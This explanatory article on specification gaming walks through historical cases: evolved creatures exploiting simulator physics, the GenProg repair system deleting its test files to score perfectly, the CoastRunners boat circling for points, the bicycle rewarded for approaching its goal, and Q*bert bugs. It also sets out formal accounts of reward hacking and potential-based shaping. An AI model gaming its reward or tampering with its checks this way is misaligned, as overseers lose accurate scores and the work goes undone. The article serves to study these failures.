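# Specification gaming first noticed as bugs, and how the cases became evidence

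## What is specification gaming, and why does it look like a bug at first?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of an AI system without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, describe a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm based on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of performing the difficult manoeuvre of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, the arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face.

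Animals also game specifications. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore small pieces off it, so that one item earned several fish.

Many of the best-known AI cases, such as a racing boat that circled for points and never finished the course, turned up in experiments about something else. They could look like faults in the code to the people running those experiments because of the way the systems search.

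### Searching for a high score

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by repeatedly copying, mutating and selecting candidates. To evolve a legged robot that walks, the computer starts with a population of control programs, runs each one and scores it using a rule called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests an obvious fitness function for this task, the distance the robot covers before it falls. The computer then copies the high-scoring programs with small random changes, drops the weaker ones and runs the new population. Any change that adds distance will spread, even if the resulting movement isn't walking.

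Reinforcement learning trains a single agent, the program that acts, rather than a population. The agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, towards actions that bring more reward. In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a household robot learns to put away a mug because it receives positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

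In both methods, the designer gives the search only the number, not the purpose behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, notes that a policy optimises the reward as implemented, and advises engineers to log real measures of the task separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that comes upon a memory error in the code that computes its reward. A programmer would call that a bug, but for the agent it is part of how the environment behaves, and using it is as valid a strategy as any other.

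Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, are a slightly different case because they can read a description of the task. Their training still has the same gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers cannot directly optimise what they want, so they use a stand-in built from human ratings, labels from other AI models or automatic checks.

Such a stand-in is called a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of what the designer wants. Designers use proxies because the true goal is sometimes reached so rarely that rewarding it alone would teach the system nothing, and sometimes, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation, nobody can write it down exactly. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, describes the usual problem with proxies: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

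### Intended value and measured score

Let U be a behaviour's intended value, meaning what the designer would think it worth after seeing all of it, and let R be its measured score. Specification gaming is behaviour with high R and low U. "High" and "low" are relative, usually to what an honest attempt at the task would get.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built this split into a set of small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each world has a reward function (R) that the agent sees and a performance function (U), hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. They note that outside such worlds the performance function exists only implicitly, and even the designer has no access to it. An experimenter can therefore plot R after every run but can't plot U.

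*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Let R be the robot's score and U the total value to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gives R = 1 and U = 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives R = 0 and U = 2. Between these plans, a search that increases R will choose the worse one. If the score counts both the attic and the bedroom, the problem disappears, because any plan that beats another on R does at least as well on U.

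A small change in the owner's true values can make a harmful reversal possible. If the score (R) counts all three rooms equally, and their true values (U) are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, no harmful reversal is possible. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, one is possible, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone (R = 2 versus 1) but are worth less to the owner (U = 2.5 versus 3).

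Skalse and colleagues call a pair of measures hackable when such a reversal exists, that is, when there are two policies π and π′ with

R(π) < R(π′) and U(π) > U(π′).

They proved that if one allows every policy, including those that choose actions at random, then R and U are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This result shows only that gaming could happen, because hackability is a property of the pair of measures rather than of a particular system's behavior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not settle whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful.

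The two measures can also agree for a long time before they diverge. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which R and U rose together early in training, then U suddenly collapsed while R kept rising. Someone who had checked the behaviour early on would have had good reason to trust the score.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

"Reward hacking" is a near-synonym of specification gaming, and writers use it mostly for systems that learn from a reward signal or are scored by one. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes them by timing. It limits reward hacking to behavior a model learns during training, while specification gaming can also include what a finished model does in use.

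Reward tampering is gaming that exploits or alters the mechanism that computes the reward, rather than exploiting a badly chosen reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms. An agent can interfere with the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its source code, or with the information that reaches the function, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes.

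Researchers use these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects appear in the environment's state. The broader usage fits the notation better, because R is high and U is low in both tampering and gaming.

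### What an optimiser can exploit

In the Lego example, the simulation worked and the scoring code ran as written, but the code measured the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the measure by also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

A sensible measure can also fail because the simulated world has an error in it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the faulty physics permitted. A high-scoring behaviour that depends on such an error is called a simulator exploit. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is the designer's false assumption, so these cases are relevant to the real world even though it has no simulator bugs. For example, the designer of a traffic-routing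 system might assume, without thinking about it, that the city's routing software has no security holes.

The remaining weak point is the test harness, the code and files used to run and score a system's output. Lehman and colleagues report a case from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. The fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. Deleting the files was reward tampering as well as an exploit of the harness.

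How a case is classified depends partly on how researchers fix it. Dharna and colleagues use only two categories, a flawed reward and a weak environment, and admit that the boundary between them is fuzzy. One of their cases comes from StarCraft II, a war game in which researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles. The agents ran out of the zone in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent computer player took over and fought for them. The researchers repaired the zone's boundary, so the case counts as a weak environment. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving the zone, Dharna and colleagues would have classified it as a flawed reward.

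An ordinary coding error differs from specification gaming. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they changed the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that the change had disabled its main motor. Lehman and colleagues report that the arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The disabled motor didn't help any candidate score better. It made the task harder, but the arm still did what the researchers had asked, and they noticed a problem because evolution had slowed down.

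A bug that nothing exploits appears only by chance, and may never appear if it needs an unusual combination of circumstances. But if a bug raises the score, selection spreads it. The first candidate to trigger it by accident leaves more copies than its rivals, and some generations later most of the population exploits a glitch that no human tester would have found.

### Reading a suspiciously good score

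An implausibly good score in an experiment's log has three possible explanations, and the score alone doesn't show which is correct. The system may really have succeeded. The code may contain a mistake that produces a high number whatever the system does, such as a script reading the wrong file. Or the system may be gaming the measure.

Robert Feldt ran into the problem in 1997 while evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, suspicion fell on the physics simulator because no bug could be found in the evolutionary algorithm. The evolved controllers were applying so much force that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore sometimes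 recorded no force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to what would have been a terrible landing.

Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on a problem that involves selectively forwarding an input signal, and it produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to solve it. The experimenters took this for an exploit and ran the tiny solution on every possible case, expecting to expose an error in the fitness calculation. It passed them all, so its fitness score was correct. The solution used the order in which the system evaluated its rules to perform part of the computation.

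Even experts can mistake real success for an error. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in Dharna and colleagues. A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with the AI model Claude and released in November 2026. Almost all earlier claims to have proved it were wrong, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes. This one came as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what the checkers examined. They checked whether the formal statement matched the one mathematicians mean, since otherwise the code might prove something else. They also checked whether the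 proof relied on a bug in Lean's core, which would have been an exploit of the harness. The proof passed these checks.

In none of these cases was the score enough to tell specification gaming from a plain mistake. In GenProg, a candidate caused files to be deleted, which raised every candidate's score equally, as a plain mistake might have done. In the StarCraft experiment, the rewards rose as they would in healthy training, and the researchers believed all was well until they looked at what the agents were doing.

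A mistake in the code is a reasonable first guess, and for a simulator exploit it is correct but incomplete. "Bug" describes the code, and "gaming" describes behaviour in relation to what somebody wanted, so one event can be both. Feldt's overflow was clearly a bug, and the controllers that depended on it had high R and very low U. Gaming can also occur without a bug, as with the upended Lego block, and the arm with the dead motor had a bug but was not a case of gaming.

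## How did evolved designs exploit the physics they were tested in?

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, wanted to create animated creatures without designing them by hand. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes populations of several hundred creatures built from blocks. A computer tested each creature in a simulated world, on a task such as swimming or moving over land, and bred from the best. Body and control system evolved together, so selection could change a creature's shape as easily as its movements.

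On land, the fitness function was the creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or move like snakes. According to Lehman and colleagues, who gathered this and many similar accounts from the experimenters, they instead grew tall and rigid and fell over. Falling moves a tall creature's centre of mass sideways by about half its height without muscular effort, so taller creatures covered more ground. Some turned somersaults and got further still.

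Sims kept the scoring rule but changed the start of the test. The program first ran each creature with its muscles off and no friction, and began measuring only after its centre of mass stopped sinking, by which time any tower had fallen. Height caused trouble again when he made creatures compete for a cube. Tall ones won by toppling onto it before their opponents could reach it, so he made taller creatures start further back.

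The simulated physics was right in both cases, since a real tower would fall in much the same way. Sims's swimmers and jumpers, however, depended on mistakes in the physics simulation.

### Free energy from the time step

The swimming score was speed through the water, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. The extra energy came from the way the simulator calculated motion, in small time steps rather than continuously. Sims at first used the simplest method for this, explicit Euler, which assumes that the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step stay constant until the end.

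A weight on a frictionless spring shows why this creates energy. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity and w the frequency of its swing in radians per second. The spring gives it an acceleration of −w²x. With a time step of h, the Euler method computes

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

For a weight of unit mass the energy is E = ½(v² + w²x²), so after one step it is

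new E = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²]

Multiplying out the squares gives two terms in xv, −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv, which cancel. What remains is

new E = (1 + w²h²) × E

A real spring of this kind would keep E constant, but each simulated step multiplies E by a little more than 1. On a graph of wx against v, the true motion is a circle. The Euler method moves along a tangent to that circle, so each step lands slightly outside it.

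With h = 0.01 seconds, the simulator takes 100 steps per second. At w = 1 the energy grows by about 1% in one second, because 1.0001 to the power of 100 is about 1.01. At w = 10 it grows by about 170%. At w = 20, which is only about three swings a second, it grows to fifty times its starting value.

Unlike a frictionless spring, a swimming creature loses energy to drag from the water. But if drag removes a roughly fixed share of the creature's energy each second, then above some frequency the numerical error adds more energy than drag removes. Selection for speed will then favour fast twitching. Small parts suit this well because they are light enough for a muscle to move back and forth quickly.

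Sims's published system simulated physics with a more accurate method, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta scheme that adjusted the time step based on its estimated error.

The jumpers exploited a different piece of code. Sims could score a jump by the greatest height that the lowest part of the body reached. Some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched such faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

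Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each run, and faults like these are hard to miss when watching a creature move. He points viewers of the project's film to "bloopers" that show unexpected methods of cheating. He warned other researchers that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak in a simulator, even one caused by rounding. He thought this was an amusing, though not necessarily practical, way to debug a physics program.

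### A repaired measure that failed again

Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator. He was studying how to evolve a robot's body and controller together. According to its official record, his 2008 paper, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, describes a search algorithm that needed significantly fewer fitness evaluations than a standard one. Lehman and colleagues report that the jumping experiments used two fitness functions in turn.

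The original score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced animals about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a tall tower that stood still. A tower one metre high, with its centre of gravity halfway up, scores 50 cm without moving, while a 15 cm animal that jumps 7 cm scores about 15 cm.

Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored almost nothing. In the new results, some creatures were extremely tall and had also improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. He found the cause only when he watched them. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the block being measured, swung up into the air.

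Krcah's rule failed because it tacitly assumed that the creature would land the same way up. Sims's rule takes the height of the lowest block at each moment and scores the creature by the largest of those heights, so the block that counts can change. Krcah's uses the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start. The two rules give the same score for any creature that stays upright. Once the pole turns over, the head becomes the lowest part, and Sims's rule would give a score close to zero. Lehman and colleagues don't record whether or how Krcah changed the measure a second time.

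### Shrinking to get a coarser simulation

Sims's swimmers gained energy by moving their body parts back and forth faster while the simulator's time step stayed the same. Soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues gained it by making the time step longer.

Cheney's group wanted to evolve soft robot bodies, built from cells of different materials, that could travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by estimating how stable each body was. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps than bodies with few cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells.

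When the time step h was long, the lowest cells could sink into the ground between one calculation and the next without the simulator detecting a collision. The physics engine then pushed them back out. A cell moving down at speed v could be as much as vh below the surface at the next check. If the push behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the engine treats the cell as if something had compressed that spring by vh, storing energy of ½k(vh)². Nothing in the simulation had done the work to supply this energy, and doubling the time step quadruples it.

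The creatures used this energy to vibrate and drift swiftly over the ground, which looked nothing like crawling or walking. To fix this, the researchers made three changes at once, increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a creature and changing how the time step was calculated. Lehman and colleagues report that the same system also produced gaits resembling an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop.

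### Errors outside the normal range

Several well-known exploits come from conditions that no engineer would have tried. One is Robert Feldt's aircraft brake, in which an overflow made an enormous force count as zero. Feldt (1998) explains in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* that critical systems sometimes run several versions of the same program, so that the others can mask a fault in one. This fails if all the versions go wrong on the same input, which can happen when the programmers have had similar training. Feldt proposed evolving the versions instead, varying the search settings to make them differ. He ran 16 combinations of settings five times each and tested the resulting 80 programs on 10,000 cases.

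The programs had to stop aircraft weighing between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. A good program braked smoothly and stayed within the limits of the braking system, the airframe and the pilot. Normal braking forces would never have exposed the overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the computer to store. The largest value that fits in 16 bits, for example, is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0.

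Such a fault was especially awkward for Feldt's purpose because varying the search settings cannot protect against an error in the simulator. Every version evolves in it, so all of them may come to depend on the same mistake. For this reason, Feldt warns that the evaluation environment, which he calls a single point of failure, must be free from errors. He also saw a use for the search's tendency to try things programmers don't. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed evolving programs early in a project to find out which inputs are difficult and what effects different requirements have.

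In the 2005 video game NERO, players train teams of robots that evolve while the game runs. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. The developers saw this on screen and traced it to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial software that ran the game's physics. After they closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

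William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the fitness function favored arrangements for which the model calculated lower energy. The search found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point.

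Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, and the model evidently failed to capture this when the distance was zero. The error grows with the number of atoms because it can occur for every pair. In a buckyball, each of the 60 atoms bonds with three neighbours, which makes 90 bonds, but 60 atoms piled on one point form 1,770 pairs.

Lehman and colleagues report that the annoyed physicists asked Punch's team why its algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model had not detected the violation. The physicists patched the model to prevent atoms from overlapping and ran the search again. It found new arrangements with excellent energies that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The model had passed its earlier tests because people had applied it to arrangements that atoms might really take, but as a fitness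 function it also had to give sensible answers for arrangements that they never take.

### Circuits evolved on real hardware

Researchers can avoid errors in simulated physics by not using a simulation. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved circuits directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a simple task in which the circuit received a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to output a steady high voltage for one frequency and a steady low voltage for the other.

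The task was hard because the circuit had no clock. The search could use 100 cells, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the waves repeat only every tenth of a millisecond or every millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible. Thompson also let the search ignore the rules engineers follow to make a chip behave digitally, because he wanted to see what evolution could do with the full physical behaviour of the silicon.

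Each candidate heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

When Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ both to 1, circuits that merely copied their input to their output earned a small score, because the instrument responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on these useless circuits, which were clearly a case of specification gaming. Thompson fixed the measure by setting the constants about 0.7% apart, so that copying the input earned nothing.

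The final circuit is harder to classify. After about 4,100 generations it separated the two tones without visible error. To find out how it worked, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without harming its performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connecting path to the output. They must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell add, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between nearby parts.

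The circuit depended on the part of the chip where it had evolved. When Thompson loaded it onto a different region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit's performance also dropped on a second chip of the same type.

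Temperature also affected the circuit, though less than the usual retelling suggests. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over a range of 10°C, the range the population had experienced during evolution. When he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cold evening, the output for one of the tones flickered for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues, by contrast, write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

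Sims's twitching swimmers would have gone nowhere in real water, but Thompson's circuit did tell the tones apart. Its measured score (R) was high, and so was its value to Thompson (U), who had wanted evolution to use whatever properties the silicon had. An engineer who needed a design for thousands of chips would have valued it much less. Even for that engineer, "failure to generalise" describes the problem better than "gaming", because the circuit did the intended task under the test conditions. Thompson proposed widening those conditions by testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

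### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell's experiment set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. In early trials Layzell rewarded only real oscillation, which a random network of transistors almost never produces, so the search had nothing to build on. He decided to reward the strength of any output signal, even noise. Bird and Layzell give the score as

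fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the signal, f its average frequency, k a constant, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards a frequency close to the target. A circuit at or below 60 Hz scored only its average signal strength, a, so that it could not gain frequency points by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the mains.

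Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the evolved oscillators, like Thompson's circuit, depended on their surroundings. They stopped if somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and started again when the experimenters reloaded the design, whether the iron was on or off. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and failed without it.

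Other circuits had scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and that its frequency jumped about. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The circuit board's tracks served as an aerial. The 20 readings took only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The precaution against mains hum didn't help, because these signals had much higher frequencies.

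Judged as an oscillator, the radio fits the definition of specification gaming fairly well. It scored highly but generated no signal of its own, so it would be useless away from the computers. The label fits less well than it does for a simulator exploit, because the radio waves were real and Layzell had chosen to reward amplification in the hope that it would lead to oscillation. Bird and Layzell also came to value the radio because they were interested in how new senses evolve. They argue that it was only the second device ever to construct its own sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They think a simulation could not have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which signals from the environment a circuit can receive, and nobody would have thought to include those from the computers next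 to the bench.

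## How did agents earn reward without doing the task?

Video games have built-in scores, which makes them convenient for training and comparing learning agents. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI was using games for this through a software platform called Universe, including a motorboat race called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress round the course.

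OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems played racing games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

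The benchmark would have ranked an agent that did not finish the race above people who did. Neither the game nor the training software had malfunctioned. The scoring rule had worked well enough for human players, who know they are supposed to finish a race even without points for doing so.

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies besides more careful reward design. An agent could learn by imitating human demonstrations, and since nearly all humans would try to complete the course, the agent would too. People could also rate the agent's attempts or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, such as one that favours finishing races.

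They saw weaknesses in the last idea. An agent trained on many racing games in which leaving the road brings only a small penalty might give it too little weight in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. If a neural network inferred the reward, it might also assign high reward to some situations for no sensible reason, and an agent could seek those out. The post doesn't report testing any of these remedies on the boat.

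### When a loop beats the course

OpenAI did not publish the game's point values or the length of a run, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that completing the course takes 100 steps and earns 10 points a step, for a total of 1,000 points, after which the run ends. A lap of the lagoon takes 5 steps and earns 30 points, or 6 points a step. The course earns more per step, but only until the boat finishes. A boat that circles for N steps earns 6N points, which is more than 1,000 once N reaches 167. Finishing is therefore the better plan if the designers cut every run off at 150 steps, but if they allow 1,000 steps, circling earns 6,000 points.

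Many reinforcement learning systems also discount later rewards. A discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 makes a reward that comes t steps later count only γᵗ times as much. The two plans are then worth

course = 10 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ)

loop = 6 × (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Value of the course | Value of circling for ever | Steps before circling is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
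| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 | unlimited | 167 |
| 0.995 | 788 | 1,200 | 214 |
| 0.99 | 634 | 600 | never |

In this example, discounting favors finishing the race, because circling pulls ahead only in the distant future. Circling forever has a higher discounted value only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.991. But the result depends on when the boat receives points for the course. If it received all 1,000 at the finish line, a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink them to about 370, and circling would be worth more after only 96 steps.

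Without discounting, a large prize for finishing doesn't stop the boat from circling. In a run of 1,000 steps, it can circle for 900 steps, collect 5,400 points, and then complete the course and take the prize. A penalty of 7 points per step works better, because each step in the lagoon then loses 1 point while each step of the course still gains 3.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Eighteen years before OpenAI's post, an agent learning to ride a bicycle had gone round in circles for a similar reason. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The second task is hard because the agent has to balance and steer towards the goal at the same time. A beginner that falls over every few metres will almost never reach a distant goal, so a reward given only at the goal would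 teach it very little. Shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, deals with this by adding smaller rewards along the way.

At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent whenever it rode its bicycle closer to the goal, but didn't penalize it for riding further away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory of shaping. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A circle with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away. Because only the approach counted, the agent earned reward on every lap without making any overall progress towards the goal.

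Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move loses 1 point, except that the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal except the last. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. Going straight to the goal from the farthest position earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. An agent that moves back and forth without ever going near the goal has earned more than that after 107 round trips.

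Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns each state s of the world a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting, so γ = 1, and that a state's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres. The bicycle gains a point for every metre it gets closer and loses a point for every metre it moves away. If it passes through states s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ and then returns to s₁, the shaping rewards add up to

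[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. An agent earns 40 points for entering the 20-metre circle and loses 40 for leaving it. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 9. The agent still gets a bonus of 3 for each early step forward, but it now loses 3 for each step back. It therefore loses 2 points on a round trip, the same as without shaping.

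With discounting, most of the terms still cancel. A ride of n steps from s₁ to some final state collects a discounted shaping total of

γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(s₁)

If the bicycle circles for ever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total shaping reward approaches −Φ(s₁), provided the potentials are bounded. If it rides to the goal, and the goal's potential is zero, the total is also −Φ(s₁). Shaping adds the same amount to both plans, so only the ordinary reward can make one better than the other.

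Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, for any task of this kind and any potential function, the best policies with shaping are exactly the best policies without it. Their proof uses the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

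Under the theorem, the designer can choose any potential, but some choices help much more than others. The ideal potential of a state would be the highest total reward obtainable from it. Nobody knows that number in advance, but a rough estimate can be useful. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used an agent that crossed a grid and lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the chosen direction with 80% probability and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated how many points the agent would lose on the way to the goal by dividing the number of squares left by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10.

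Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why such rewards are safe. Several learning algorithms keep a table of estimated action values and correct it with experience. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same corrections as starting the table with the potentials already in it. The shaping gives the agent a first guess about which states are good, and the agent can correct that guess with experience.

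*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee.

In a 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This fits the boat's behaviour, because it gained points by circling the lagoon back to its starting point, which no potential function allows. But potential-based shaping only preserves the behaviour that the underlying reward already favours. According to OpenAI, the whole score came from the targets, so a fix would first have required a reward for finishing the race.

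### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In the video game Q\*bert, a character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used the game as one of eight Atari games to compare two evolution strategies, which are a type of evolutionary algorithm. They wanted to know whether a very basic version from the 1970s could match a more specialised one that OpenAI had recently used.

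The basic algorithm started with one neural network, which had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round it made 798 randomly altered copies, let each copy play one game and ranked them by score alone. It then formed the next network from a weighted average of the changes in the 50 best. The researchers let a game continue after the character died, so that the search could find strategies that spanned several lives.

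The agent earned points without completing the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, and the agent collected the points and repeated the process.

The two published explanations of this cycle differ. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from killing the enemy to win an extra one. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a known bug stopped the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the first explanation is right, the game's rules worked as written but gave too many points for killing the enemy, and the researchers could have prevented the cycle by ending each game at the first death. If the second is right, the agent was using an error in the game, and a rule that relied on the game's count of lives would not have helped.

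The other exploit was certainly a bug, and it was previously unknown. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, and the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly for reasons the researchers could not explain. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug either.

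The score of nearly a million depends on the experimenters' time limit as well as on the agent. They stopped each game after 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames. As with the boat in the lagoon, the agent seemed likely to keep earning points for as long as the game ran.

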